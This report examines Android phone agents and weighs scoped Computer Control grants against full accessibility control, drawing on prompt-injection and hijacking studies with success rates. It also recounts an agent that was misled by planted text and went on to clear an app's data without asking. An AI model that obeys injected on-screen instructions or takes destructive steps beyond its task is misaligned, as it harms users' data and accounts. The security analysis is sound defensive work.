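# What risks remain when a phone agent gets narrow permissions instead of full accessibility control

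## What does an agent get with full accessibility control, and what with a scoped grant?

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in phone apps for a user by reading the screen, tapping, swiping and typing. On Android, an agent can get this ability in two main ways. The first is the accessibility service, which can read the screen and act in other apps. It was made for people with disabilities, and screen readers for blind users depend on it. An agent has full accessibility control once the user has enabled its accessibility service for the whole phone. The second way is a scoped grant, a permission limited to named apps, functions or sessions. Android's main scoped grant comes from a framework called Computer Control, which Google's assistant Gemini has used since March 2026 to prepare food orders and ride bookings.

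How much harm the narrower permission prevents is in dispute, and much of the dispute turns on details of what each permission hands over.

### How a phone agent carries out a task

Google's developer guide *Android Computer Control* includes the sample request "Reorder the groceries I bought last week." To fulfill it, the agent takes a screenshot of the grocery app, a model infers the next action from the picture, and the agent performs that action on the app's interface. The agent repeats these steps in a loop. The first screenshot might show the app's home page, so the agent taps the order history. The second shows a list of past orders, and the agent taps last week's. After some more rounds, the items are in the cart. An agent with an accessibility service can run the same loop, and it can also read the app's text and buttons as structured data.

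All this happens inside the app as the user left it, with the account signed in and the delivery address saved. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a real run on a Samsung phone with Zomato, an Indian food delivery app. Gemini opened the app, got past a screen about dark mode, searched for the restaurant, found the dish, picked the portion size and added it to the cart. It then stopped and left the payment to the user.

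Each step an agent takes depends on what it has just read, and other people write much of what an app displays. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text or images where an agent will read them, to make the agent treat them as instructions. Google's help page for the Gemini feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, warns that such instructions can be in a website, an email or an app's own content, where the agent can see them but the user can't. Google's examples of possible results are an order placed without confirmation, a changed delivery address and messages sent through the app's chat.

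How much an attacker gains from a successful injection depends on which apps, accounts and actions the agent can use. That access also limits where the agent can do harm by mistake, such as when it misreads a screen. Scoped grants apply least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. An agent reordering groceries needs the grocery app but not the user's messages, bank app or phone settings.

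### What an accessibility service can read and do

Google's technical reference, *AccessibilityService*, opens with the rule that developers should use accessibility services only to assist people with disabilities. The powers it then describes are broad because a screen reader has to work in every app.

An accessibility service can read the content of the windows on the screen if it declares that capability in its configuration. Android supplies the content as a tree of interface elements. With a further declaration, the service can also take screenshots. Android notifies the service of events it has registered for, such as clicks, text changes, scrolls, new windows and notifications. The service can therefore follow what the user does from one app to the next, even when the agent has no task. It can also receive key presses before apps do and withhold them.

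The service can also perform touch-screen gestures and "global actions", which work whichever app is in front. These include going back, going to the home screen, showing recent apps, opening the notifications, quick settings or power menu, locking the screen, and answering or hanging up calls. The service can also draw graphics on top of other apps. The permission therefore doesn't confine the grocery agent to the grocery app. The agent can go to the home screen, open the messaging app and continue there without Android asking the user again.

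Developers can configure an accessibility service to listen only to specific apps, but the service's own code can change that list at any time while it runs. The user can only turn the service on or off as a whole. If an agent's maker says that it will access only a few apps, the user is relying on the maker's word and code.

Even an accessibility service can't read everything. The system reports only windows that a sighted user could interact with, so if a dialog blocks everything behind it, the service gets only the dialog. To read old messages, an agent has to open the messaging app and scroll. Apps can also protect a window, as banking apps often do, and a screenshot of secure content fails with an error. Google lists that error for screenshots but lists no matching one for reading a window's text.

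Device authentication is another obstacle, because a simulated tap cannot supply a fingerprint or a face. But malware has avoided the biometric check by using an accessibility service to switch a phone to PIN authentication, according to MITRE's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques.

Only the user can start an accessibility service, by turning it on in the device settings. It stops when the user turns it off there or when the service disables itself. Until then, the agent keeps all of these powers, even after it finishes its task.

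Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps on Google Play from using an accessibility service to initiate, plan and execute actions autonomously, as a phone agent typically does. It allows fixed scripts of the form "if this happens, do that". It also allows verified accessibility tools to act autonomously where this serves their core purpose of helping people with disabilities. A general voice assistant does not qualify as such a tool, even if it helps some users with motor impairments. Apps that don't qualify must also explain in the app, separately from other disclosures, what data they collect through the service, and get the user's active consent.

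Google (2025) presented the ban on autonomous use as a clarification of existing rules and put it into effect on January 28, 2026. Google said such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. But these are store rules, so they do not remove the accessibility service from Android or bind an agent that the user installs from somewhere else. Some users may also get a technical restriction. Android Authority, a news site, found that Google was working on limits for accessibility services in Advanced Protection Mode, Android's optional high-security setting.

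### Computer Control, step by step

Under Computer Control, by contrast, an assistant has no access to any app's screen until it opens a session, and each session has a list of apps attached.

To request a scoped grant, the assistant must hold a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. Google reserves the framework for assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled. In an independent reading of Android's source code published in March 2026, utzcoz found that the system checks the assistant's signing certificate against certificates it already knows. So users cannot give this permission to another agent they install from an app store.

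The request names up to six target apps, which the assistant will operate one after another. Google says the system allows one active session at a time, but the code that utzcoz read had a limit of five. The two accounts may describe different versions of the framework, and the limit could change again.

Next, Android asks the user for approval in its own dialog, so the assistant cannot skip the request or reword the choices. utzcoz found three buttons: "Always Allow", "Don't Allow" and "Allow", which covers only that session. The dialog also defends against tapjacking, in which a hostile app draws something over a button to trick the user into pressing it. If the phone is locked, Android refuses to create the session.

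A permitted app is one that the user has allowed the agent to operate. It is not entirely clear how finely the user can choose. In the code from March, "Always Allow" sets a standing permission for the assistant, and later sessions skip the dialog. But Google describes a dialog that appears when the framework first tries to interact with a given app. This matches *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, in which Singh (2026) had to approve each app separately in November.

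Once the assistant has permission, the system creates a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, and runs the permitted apps there. The user can keep using the physical screen. The assistant can launch a target app, capture the virtual display's contents and send it taps, swipes and text. utzcoz traced these inputs to a simulated touchscreen, keyboard and directional pad that the system creates for the session. After each action, the assistant can wait for a signal that the screen has settled, which comes two seconds after a tap and three after an app launch. The app's developer doesn't need to do anything to support this.

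In the system's code, utzcoz found two versions of the rule that controls which apps may open on the virtual display. The strict version allows only the target apps, while the older one allows every app except the component that shows Android's permission requests. A feature flag (a switch that lets Google turn code on or off) selects between them. Both versions block the permission component, so an agent cannot use the virtual display to press "Allow" on a request for further permissions.

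The last step is the handover, in which the assistant can return control to the user or the user can take it. Google suggests this for confirming a transaction or for content that a person has to acknowledge. The framework provides the mechanism, and the assistant chooses when to use it. The documented flow does not include a step where Android itself recognizes a payment page and stops the agent. A session closes when the assistant closes it, the assistant's process dies or the system terminates it.

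### Gemini's use of the framework

Gemini is the only assistant publicly known to run on Computer Control. 9to5Google found a new "Screen automation" entry in the settings of a test version of Android 16. The only app listed under it was the Google app, which provides Gemini, and the default was to ask every time.

The feature has grown quickly. Siddiqui dates its start to March 2026, on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and then on Google's Pixel 10, with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. By July, Google was citing more than 40 apps. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company extended the beta to the UK, India and Japan on November 10. The beta is open to adults with recent premium phones, including the Pixel 11 and Samsung's latest folding models. The announcement, *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026), added the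 first Motorola phone.

Google has not published the full list of supported apps, but Siddiqui found it on several phones. Google delivers the list from its servers, and each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a counterfeit app cannot pass as the real one. On November 12, the list for the stable version of Android 17 held 114 apps, eight more than two days before, and a test version of Android had another 20. Gemini cannot operate Swiggy or Zepto because they are not on the list, though their rivals Zomato and the grocery app Blinkit are.

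Most apps on the list fit the errands that Google advertises, such as food, rides, travel and shopping, but the list also includes Slack, Microsoft Teams, Outlook and Word. Word and Outlook did not work yet when Siddiqui wrote. Gemini needs the user's permission to access a listed app, but users can permit only listed apps, and Google alone decides which apps to list.

Singh tried the feature on a Pixel 10 with Uber, Blinkit and Zomato. Gemini compared ride prices to the airport and checked for a surcharge, added groceries to a cart, and repeated an old coffee order. The last two tasks took some back-and-forth. A small window showed Gemini working and had controls to stop the task or take over. Gemini left the final payment to the user each time.

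*Android's Agentic Future*, Google's post on security and privacy, makes several commitments about this feature. Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to, and it can access only the apps the user has allowed, not the rest of the device. It "is designed to require user confirmation before making purchases". The user can watch the work live, and a notification they cannot dismiss stays on the screen while Gemini is operating an app. Google also promised to add settings for individual apps during 2026, and a record in Android's Privacy Dashboard of which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used.

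Google commits more firmly to limiting Gemini to permitted apps than to getting the user's approval before it acts. It says Gemini cannot go beyond the permitted apps, and Android has code to enforce that limit. On approval, Google's help page says only that Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends a message or changes a delivery address, and that it may pause for passwords, payment details and the completion of a transaction. The same page lists a purchase without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make. Google adds that its safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks, that watching the task is the most important protection, and that the user is responsible for what Gemini does. It advises against using the feature for emergencies or for tasks with sensitive information.

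The virtual display limits which apps Gemini sees, but the content of those apps still leaves the phone. Google said at the launch that it processes the contents of the virtual screen in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*.

### App functions and notification access

An agent can also work without using the screen. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* presents AppFunctions alongside Computer Control. With AppFunctions, an app's developer offers specific functions that an agent can discover and call. A gallery app, for example, might offer a photo search. The agent sends the search terms and gets pictures back without seeing or operating the rest of the app.

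Here the developer decides what the agent can do. utzcoz found that Android checks each call against a list of approved agents and a permission specific to that agent and app, and keeps a log of calls for seven days. According to Thurrott's *Google Outlines How AI Agents Will Interact with Android Apps*, Gemini on the Galaxy S26 uses such functions for calendar, notes and tasks. Some apps have server-side connections to Gemini that serve the same purpose. Google says Gemini uses a connection where one exists and operates the screen only in apps that have none.

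Notification access is an Android permission to read notifications from all apps. Its coverage is nearly as wide as an accessibility service's, but it is easy to mistake for a narrow grant because it is a single permission and gives no control over the screen. An agent that uses this access to track a grocery delivery also receives previews of private messages and every other app's notifications.

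### The two permissions compared

| | Full accessibility control | Scoped grant through Computer Control |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | Window content in any app on the screen; events such as clicks, text changes and notifications; screenshots, except of secure windows | Screenshots of the apps on the virtual display |
| Where it can act | Any app that the user could open, plus system functions such as quick settings and the power menu | Up to six target apps per session under the strict rule; under the older rule, other apps too, but never Android's permission requests |
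| Who may hold it | Any app whose accessibility service the user turns on; on Google Play, only verified accessibility tools may use it to act autonomously | Preinstalled assistants with a privileged permission; Gemini is the only known user |
| How it ends | The user turns the service off in the settings, or the service disables itself | The user stops the task, the assistant closes the session or its process dies, or the system ends the session; an "Always Allow" answer outlasts the session until the user changes it |

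## Which attacks does a scoped grant stop?

A scoped grant limits the damage that an attacker can do after taking control of an agent. A simple model shows how much that can be worth:

expected harm = exposure to hostile content × attack success rate × harm within reach

Exposure is the number of times a year the agent reads content an attacker has planted. The attack success rate is the share of those times the agent does what the attacker wanted. The third factor is the damage an attacker can do with the agent's reach, which means the apps, accounts and actions available to whoever controls the agent's behavior.

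A scoped grant mainly reduces the third factor, because the agent can't open most apps. It can also lower exposure, since an agent that can't open the email app never reads a hostile email there. The grant does little to the attack success rate, because inside a permitted app the same model reads the same text with the same weaknesses.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that two agents each read hostile content 10 times a year and obey it in 20% of cases, so attackers take control of each agent twice a year. The first agent can open twenty sensitive apps and the second can open two. If an attacker can do $100 of damage in every app, the expected harm is:

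- with twenty apps, 10 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $4,000 a year
- with two apps, 10 × 0.2 × $200 = $400 a year

Scoping cuts the expected harm by 90%. Without scoping, the first agent's maker would have to cut the attack success rate from 20% to 2% to get the same result.

But apps differ in how much damage they allow, so which apps the user permits matters more than how many. Suppose an attacker can take $1,050 through the bank app and $50 through each of the other nineteen, which again adds up to $2,000. Permitting only a food app and a grocery app exposes $100, and the expected harm falls to $200 a year. If the user permits the bank app instead of the grocery app, $1,100 is exposed and the expected harm falls only to $2,200 a year.

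The model may also understate the danger of the first agent, because an attacker with access to several apps can combine them, for example by requesting a password reset in one and reading the code in another. Or it may overstate the harm, because an attacker may want only one thing, such as a single payment. There is also no good estimate of how often an agent will encounter an attack. In the studies below, the researchers planted the hostile content themselves, so their success rates apply only after an agent has encountered it.

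Makers can also try to lower the attack success rate, but the results are less dependable. In *DIBench* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive content for phone agents, a defensive prompt cut the success rate of one type of injection from 43.7% to 20.0% when the AppAgent framework ran on the model Qwen3-VL. With another framework and an older model, the same type of injection succeeded slightly more often with the defense (46.7%) than without it (44.6%). An attacker can also keep trying new wordings until one works.

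If Android enforces a limit on which apps the agent can use, that limit holds no matter how the model responds. This is the main argument for scoping, and it applies to mistakes as well as attacks.

### Attacks that need the rest of the phone

In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that a limit on which apps an agent can use should block. They used two open-source frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, which read the screen mainly through the data that Android prepares for accessibility services. The researchers gave the agent an ordinary task, such as summarizing a grocery list, and planted an instruction in something it would read during the task.

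The tested attacks hid instructions in nine places. Some were ordinary content, such as a note, a calendar entry, a contact's details or the terms and conditions on a web page. Others were a notification, windows drawn over an app, and an interface element that appeared in the accessibility data but not on the screen. In eight of the places, the instruction was meant to make the agent open Android's Settings, find the phone's build number and include it in its answer. The build number is harmless, but to find it the agent has to enter an app that its task doesn't require. The ninth place was a guide that MobileRun consults when it plans a task, and there the goals were more harmful, such as passing on sensitive information.

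Across 420 trials, the attack success rate depended heavily on the model and the framework:

| Framework | With Gemma4:31B | With Qwen3.6:35B |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 82.2% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use | 75.0% | 15.0% |

The researchers ran only five trials for each combination of hiding place, configuration and model, all on one family of phones, so the exact percentages could change in a larger test.

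An agent with a scoped grant for only the notes app would fail when it tried to open Settings, but it could still accept the planted instruction. Deivasigamani and colleagues measured acceptance separately, as the share of trials in which the agent took the instruction into its reasoning or plan. It ranged from 32.5% for Mobile-Use with Qwen to 92.2% for MobileRun with Gemma. An agent confined to the notes app would probably accept the instruction about as often, since it would read the same note. The attacker would then need a goal the agent could carry out inside that app, such as deleting the user's notes.

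The paper recommends a check before an agent moves from one app to another, for instance when it tries to open Settings while summarizing a note. A scoped grant is a crude version of this check. It ignores whether the task justifies the move, but it doesn't rely on the model to detect that something is wrong.

Control of the whole phone can also lead to worse harm than a leaked build number. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that corrupted the reasoning of an agent built with AppAgent and got it to factory-reset a test phone. An agent limited to a food app could not have reset the phone.

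*Cloak and Dagger* (2017) is the fullest demonstration of phone-wide reach, though it predates today's phone agents. Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues built a malicious app that combined an accessibility service with permission to draw overlays, which are windows on top of other apps. The accessibility service let the app tap and type, and the overlay hid those actions from the user.

The researchers tested the attack on 20 people at their institution. The participants pressed three buttons in what looked like a tutorial, and these presses turned on the app's accessibility service. While a video of about 20 seconds played, the app installed a second app and gave it every permission. Later, when the participants logged in to Facebook with test credentials, the first app stole the password. For comparison, each participant also did both tasks without an attack, in random order. None suspected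 an attack, though two noticed glitches in the fake login caused by bugs in the prototype.

Some of the conditions were specific to that time. Back then, Android automatically gave the overlay permission to apps from Google Play. Since Android 12, the system has blocked touches that pass through unsafe overlays, with a few exceptions, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android display*.

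The app in this study was ordinary malware, which gives an attacker more control than a prompt injection does. An attacker using prompt injection is limited to the actions that the agent's software offers, which may not include drawing overlays. But an agent with full accessibility control could change a setting, install an app or approve a permission by tapping. An agent under Computer Control can't approve permissions, and the strict rule also keeps it out of Settings unless the user has permitted that app.

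### Attacks from another app on the same phone

A malicious app can also attack an agent from outside, by changing what the agent sees or where its taps land. Wu and colleagues tested such attacks on five open-source agent frameworks and four commercial agents. They did not name the commercial agents, all of which used an accessibility service. They assumed that the user had installed a harmless-looking app from the attacker, and that the app might have tricked the user into granting it more permissions, such as the overlay permission.

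The tests covered 11 types of attack, eight of them in ten trials per agent. Agents were vulnerable to 6.3 types on average, and AppAgent was vulnerable to eight, the most of any agent.

Two of the most effective attacks redirected the agent's taps. In one, an invisible overlay covered a button, so a tap on the button opened the attacker's page. In the other, a pop-up appeared after the agent had decided where to tap but before it did so. Each attack worked in all ten trials against seven of the nine agents. (The paper's introduction claims that all nine agents failed against both, but the detailed results contradict this.)

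On-screen instructions to do something else worked less consistently. They succeeded against all five frameworks, in two to ten of the ten trials. They worked against only one of the four commercial agents, and only when that agent read the screen as an image. But a fake app that copied the internal name of a real one could fool all four.

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) told agents to log in to the messaging app WeChat, and a malicious app put a fake login page in front of the real one. All five open-source frameworks in the study entered the user's credentials on the fake page in all 20 trials.

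The same researchers showed that models can read text that people can't see. At 2% opacity, which is fainter than people normally notice, six models each read a planted sentence in at least 18 of 20 trials. The agents also read text in the screenshot corners that the phone's rounded screen hides from the user. These tests did not measure whether the models would obey the text.

Besides limiting apps, developers can defend against such attacks by changing the agent itself. Wu and colleagues made the Mobile-Agent-v2 framework recheck the screen before each action and match its actions more closely to on-screen elements. Invisible overlays and pop-ups, which had worked every time, then stopped working, and injected on-screen text worked in two of ten trials instead of all ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent list the apps it expects to use in each task and recheck the screen when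 an unexpected app comes to the front. This resembles a scoped grant, but the agent's own software has to enforce it.

### Attacks on the debugging bridge

All five frameworks in Zhang and colleagues' study run on a computer and control the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool, so they don't need an accessibility service. Three of the frameworks that Wu and colleagues tested also act only through the bridge, and Deivasigamani and colleagues connected their test phones to a computer through it. These experiments are therefore evidence about agents with phone-wide control in general, and only some of them are evidence about accessibility services.

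The distinction matters for three of the seven attacks that Zhang and colleagues developed:

- Four frameworks save each screenshot on the phone before copying it to the computer. A malicious app altered the image in between, in 19 or 20 of 20 trials.
- Three frameworks send some or all of the text they type in a form that other apps can receive. A malicious app without any permissions captured sensitive text in all 20 trials.
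- Four frameworks pass text from the model to the computer's command line without making it safe. In all 20 trials, planted text started a program on the computer.

Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks. But the attacks require a malicious app on the phone, an agent in the middle of a task, and debugging switched on. Zhang told The Hacker News, a security news site, that his team had no evidence that anyone had used the techniques outside a controlled setting. The site checked the frameworks' code on July 17, 2026 and found that the weaknesses behind these three attacks were still there.

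An agent under Computer Control would avoid all three, because it receives screenshots and enters text through Android itself. An agent using an accessibility service should avoid them too if it runs entirely on the phone. So it would be wrong to count these attacks as harm that narrow permissions prevent.

### What the virtual display separates

A Computer Control session has its own display and input devices, so the agent doesn't see or tap the notifications and apps on the physical screen. Android also prevents the virtual display from taking input focus, as utzcoz found.

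Android enforces this separation outside the assistant. *Move the core computer control logic to system server*, an Android code change mirrored by the e Foundation, put the main controls into a central system process. The assistant's process can perform only "limited safe operations" on the session and its display. Even if a prompt injection changes the assistant's requests, it can't change which ones Android accepts.

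However, Android Authority found that an assistant can ask for the virtual display to stay unlocked when the phone locks, so locking the phone may not stop a task already under way.

None of the four studies ran an agent on a virtual display. In the next table, the middle column gives test results against agents with phone-wide control. The right column is inferred from the design of Computer Control and assumes that Android applies the strict rule, which lets only the session's target apps open on the virtual display.

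| Attack | Tested result with phone-wide control | Inferred effect of a scoped grant on a virtual display |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the agent from its task into Settings | Worked in 15% to 82% of trials, depending on model and framework (Deivasigamani and colleagues) | **Removes** it, unless Settings is a permitted app |
| Instructions that appear only in accessibility data | Worked in 40% to 95% of trials (Deivasigamani and colleagues) | **Removes** it if the agent receives only screenshots |
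| Altered screenshot files, intercepted typing and commands on the computer | Worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials against the vulnerable frameworks (Zhang and colleagues) | **Removes** them, but only because the agent doesn't use the debugging bridge |
| Invisible overlays and pop-ups from another app | Each worked in every trial against seven of nine agents (Wu and colleagues) | **Makes them harder**, because an overlay on the physical screen is not on the agent's display |
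| Fake login page from another app | Worked in every trial against five frameworks (Zhang and colleagues) | **Makes it harder**, because the other app can't open on the agent's display |
| Fake app with a real app's internal name | Worked against all four commercial agents (Wu and colleagues) | **Makes it harder** for Gemini, whose app list includes signing certificates |
| Instructions in a permitted app's own content | For a planted note, worked in 0% to 100% of trials, depending on model and framework (Deivasigamani and colleagues) | **Leaves** the hijack, but limits what the attacker can do with it |
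| Nearly invisible text | Six models read it in at least 18 of 20 trials; obedience not measured (Zhang and colleagues) | **Leaves** it if the text is in a permitted app's content |
| Malicious app that reads typed text through its own accessibility service | Worked in every trial against five frameworks (Zhang and colleagues) | Probably **leaves** it, because the grant limits the agent and not the other app |

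The entries on overlays and fake pages are the least certain. A window on the physical screen should not appear in a screenshot of another display, but a hostile app might be able to draw on the virtual display itself, a possibility that would need testing.

Under the older, looser rule, the agent could open Settings on the virtual display, and much of the benefit of scoping would disappear.

### Why the signed-in account is still exposed

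Google compares running an app on the virtual display to casting, in which a phone sends an app's picture to another screen. The comparison fits because the app itself doesn't change. According to Google's documentation, the assistant interacts with target apps using "their existing local data and context", so the grocery app on the virtual display is still signed in as the user.

The virtual display isolates the app's screen but not the user's account. If a hijacked agent orders groceries or sends a message there, the order is real and the message carries the user's name. Closing the session removes the display but doesn't cancel the order or recall the message. Hostile content can also arrive through the account, for example in a message from another user of the app.

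Isolating the user's account would take a different measure, such as giving the agent a separate account with its own payment card and a low spending limit. The agent could then use the grocery app without access to the user's order history or main card. Computer Control, as Google describes it, doesn't create such an account.

In the invented example, the scoped grant protects the eighteen apps that the second agent can't open. If the bank app is one of the two it can open, the $1,050 there is as exposed as before.

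## Do injected instructions still work inside a permitted app?

Injected instructions still work inside a permitted app because Android can limit which apps an agent opens but can't check who wrote the text inside them. A shopping app's screen mixes the store's own buttons with user-generated content (messages, reviews, comments and profiles written by other people). The model receives all of this in one screenshot, along with the user's request.

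Android then receives only a tap, which looks the same whether the model was following the user's request or instructions in a stranger's review. This is why narrowing permissions reduces the attack success rate so little in the harm model above.

### From a product review to an unwanted tap

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a shopping app. The user asks the agent to find reviews that discuss battery life. An attacker has posted a review with an instruction to add the product to the cart. The task requires the agent to read the reviews, so the instruction reaches the model. The model picks "Add to Cart" as its next action, and the agent taps the button.

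All of this stays within the permission the user granted. The agent never left the shopping app, and the user could have pressed the same button. An item in the cart costs nothing until someone pays for it, but other buttons in the app have greater consequences.

### Attackers who can only post content

MIRAGE is also the name of the system that Guo and colleagues built to produce such attacks in bulk. They assumed an attacker who can post ordinary content but can't change the agent, the app or Android.

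The researchers started with 96 screenshots from ten popular apps. A model marked where other people's content appears, such as reviews, comments, usernames and photos. For each place, the system wrote a harmless user request and a piece of attacker text, and an image editor drew the text into the screenshot in the app's style. After removing faulty images and balancing the set, the researchers had 1,111 test cases. These covered 11 attacker goals, including getting the agent to tap the wrong item, follow an account, open an outside link, turn on a permission, or end the task early.

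Each model saw one screenshot and one request and had to name its next action. The attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action instead of the one the request called for. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did worst, with an attack success rate of 30.2%. The other four were open-weight Chinese models, and the best of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, had an attack success rate of 23.0%.

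The rates varied more between apps than between models:

| App | Average attack success rate, five models | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43% | 59 |
| X | 35% | 117 |
| Facebook | 30% | 131 |
| Temu | 30% | 136 |
| Instagram | 25% | 129 |
| Shop | 25% | 85 |
| Telegram | 25% | 99 |
| Spotify | 24% | 123 |
| WhatsApp | 21% | 97 |
| TikTok | 20% | 135 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much of the screen shows other people's content. Reviews on Amazon and posts on X take up large areas, while chat bubbles and short captions leave less room for an attack. Amazon's figure is less certain than the others because it comes from the fewest cases, and those cases cover only seven of the 11 attacker goals.

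Success depended most on the attacker's goal. GPT-4o-mini followed 88% of suggestions to wait and 50% of suggestions to swipe. Attempts to make the models tap a different item, follow an account, turn on a permission or end the task worked in about 17% to 26% of cases. Text that called for a long press or the back gesture worked least often, since ordinary posts rarely mention either. A high success rate doesn't imply much harm, because a pointless wait only delays the user.

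How realistic a forged image looked had almost no correlation with how many models it fooled (−0.03).

The test used single screenshots, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake a step later or made it worse. It included no frontier model and no model built specifically for operating phones. The researchers wrote each request so that at least three places on the screen were plausible to tap, including the places that could hold the attacker's text, but they didn't measure how often the same models chose wrongly on clean screenshots. Some of the attacks counted as successful may therefore have been ordinary mistakes.

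### What happens after the first wrong step

*Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of attacker on agents carrying out whole tasks. Its tool, AgentHazard, replaces chosen text in an Android app while the agent is using it. The main test ran seven agents, most with more than one model, on 58 tasks in eight apps.

Hand-written attacks misled the agents in 28.8% of cases on average. A bare "Click here!" worked in only 9.8%, but adding something related to the task, such as a promise that the click would enable the delete function, raised the rate to 24.8%. This takes an attacker little effort, because most apps have only a few common uses and their users' requests are easy to guess.

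The hand-written attacks were best at making an agent stop early, which worked in 43.1% of cases. They produced a wrong click in 34.9% and made the agent leave the screen, for instance by going to the home screen, in 8.5%. Repeating a lure five times didn't help the attacker. Combining all three types of attack raised the success rate to 83.3%, but the researchers tried that on only 18 tasks with one agent.

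In one case, the user asked the agent to delete a single recipe from a recipe app. Planted text claimed that the task was infeasible. The agent concluded that the app was broken, went to Android's settings and cleared all of the app's data without asking the user, which deleted every recipe. The planted text hadn't mentioned settings or data, so the agent took the most damaging step without being instructed to.

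A grant limited to the recipe app would have kept the agent out of Settings, at least under the strict rule, but the agent could still have deleted the recipes one at a time inside the app.

Liu and colleagues also compared agents that read the screen as text with agents that look at screenshots, on 840 single-step tasks from commercial apps. With GPT-4o, attacks misled the text version in 29.2% of cases and the screenshot version in 42.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 16.3% and 21.8%. An assistant under Computer Control works from screenshots, so it may be easier to mislead with visible text. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

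### Attackers who own the permitted app

An app's developer controls the whole screen, not just the few lines a reviewer can write, and can show an agent things that the user never sees. In *Effective and Stealthy One-Shot Jailbreaks on Deployed Mobile Vision–Language Agents*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2025) built three malicious apps for messaging, notes and smart-home control that displayed a planted instruction only while an agent was operating them.

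The researchers tried 40 instructions on an agent framework called Mobile-Agent-E with six models. They recorded how often the instruction entered the agent's plan and how often the agent carried it out:

| Model | Entered the plan | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 87.5% | 25.0% |
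| Qwen-VL-Max | 95.0% | 5.0% |

Qwen-VL-Max accepted almost every injected instruction but could rarely complete one. That inability is poor protection, since a more capable version might accept the instructions just as readily and succeed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 4.2% of the openly harmful instructions but 56.3% of those that looked harmless. Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently protects less against requests that seem ordinary, and most of what an attacker wants from a shopping or messaging app is ordinary. All six models are now old, and the agent worked through the debugging bridge, so the exact rates don't carry over to Gemini on a virtual display.

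Limiting an agent to certain apps helps more against a malicious developer than against a malicious reviewer. The developer already has the user's data in that app and runs the servers behind it, so they gain little from hijacking the agent unless it can reach other apps. Ding and colleagues found that an agent misled in the notes app could go on to perform sensitive actions in an email app. This attack would fail if the notes app were the only permitted app. A reviewer starts with no access to the user's account, so a hijack gives them some even if the agent never leaves the app.

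Gemini's app list also makes attacks by malicious developers harder. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) examines repackaged apps, altered copies of genuine apps, using 13 open-source apps and five agents. Gemini's certificate check should reject such copies. A listed developer could still turn malicious, or someone could tamper with a listed app before the developer signs it.

### How often do injections work on the newest models?

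The models in these phone studies are well behind the best of 2026. For newer models, the main evidence comes from system cards, in which developers report how they tested a model before release.

Two of these documents use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that collected attacks through a public competition. The attacks try to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports results on 1,130 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses a larger set of 1,810. Both give the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

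| Model | Anthropic's set of 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's set of 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both columns, did worse on the larger set. The conditions also differed. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and competitors' models through their public services, while OpenAI's result is for a version of Astra with safeguards on. With a single attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol.

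These scores pool coding, tool use and computer use, which can hide a weakness on graphical interfaces. According to VentureBeat, no injection worked against Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in a coding test with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic has since made much progress in at least one graphical setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

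Some of this progress should carry over to phones. The same model can read web pages and app screenshots, and one that has learned to ignore injected instructions on web pages will probably ignore many of them in apps. A frontier model would likely do much better on MIRAGE than the five models in that study.

But the low rates come from tests where the attacker wanted something serious, and such requests are easier to recognize as hostile. MIRAGE counted any wrong tap that served the attacker, and its planted text read like ordinary content. A model with an excellent score on Gray Swan's benchmark could still add the wrong phone charger to the cart. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that all such percentages are shares of attack attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach.

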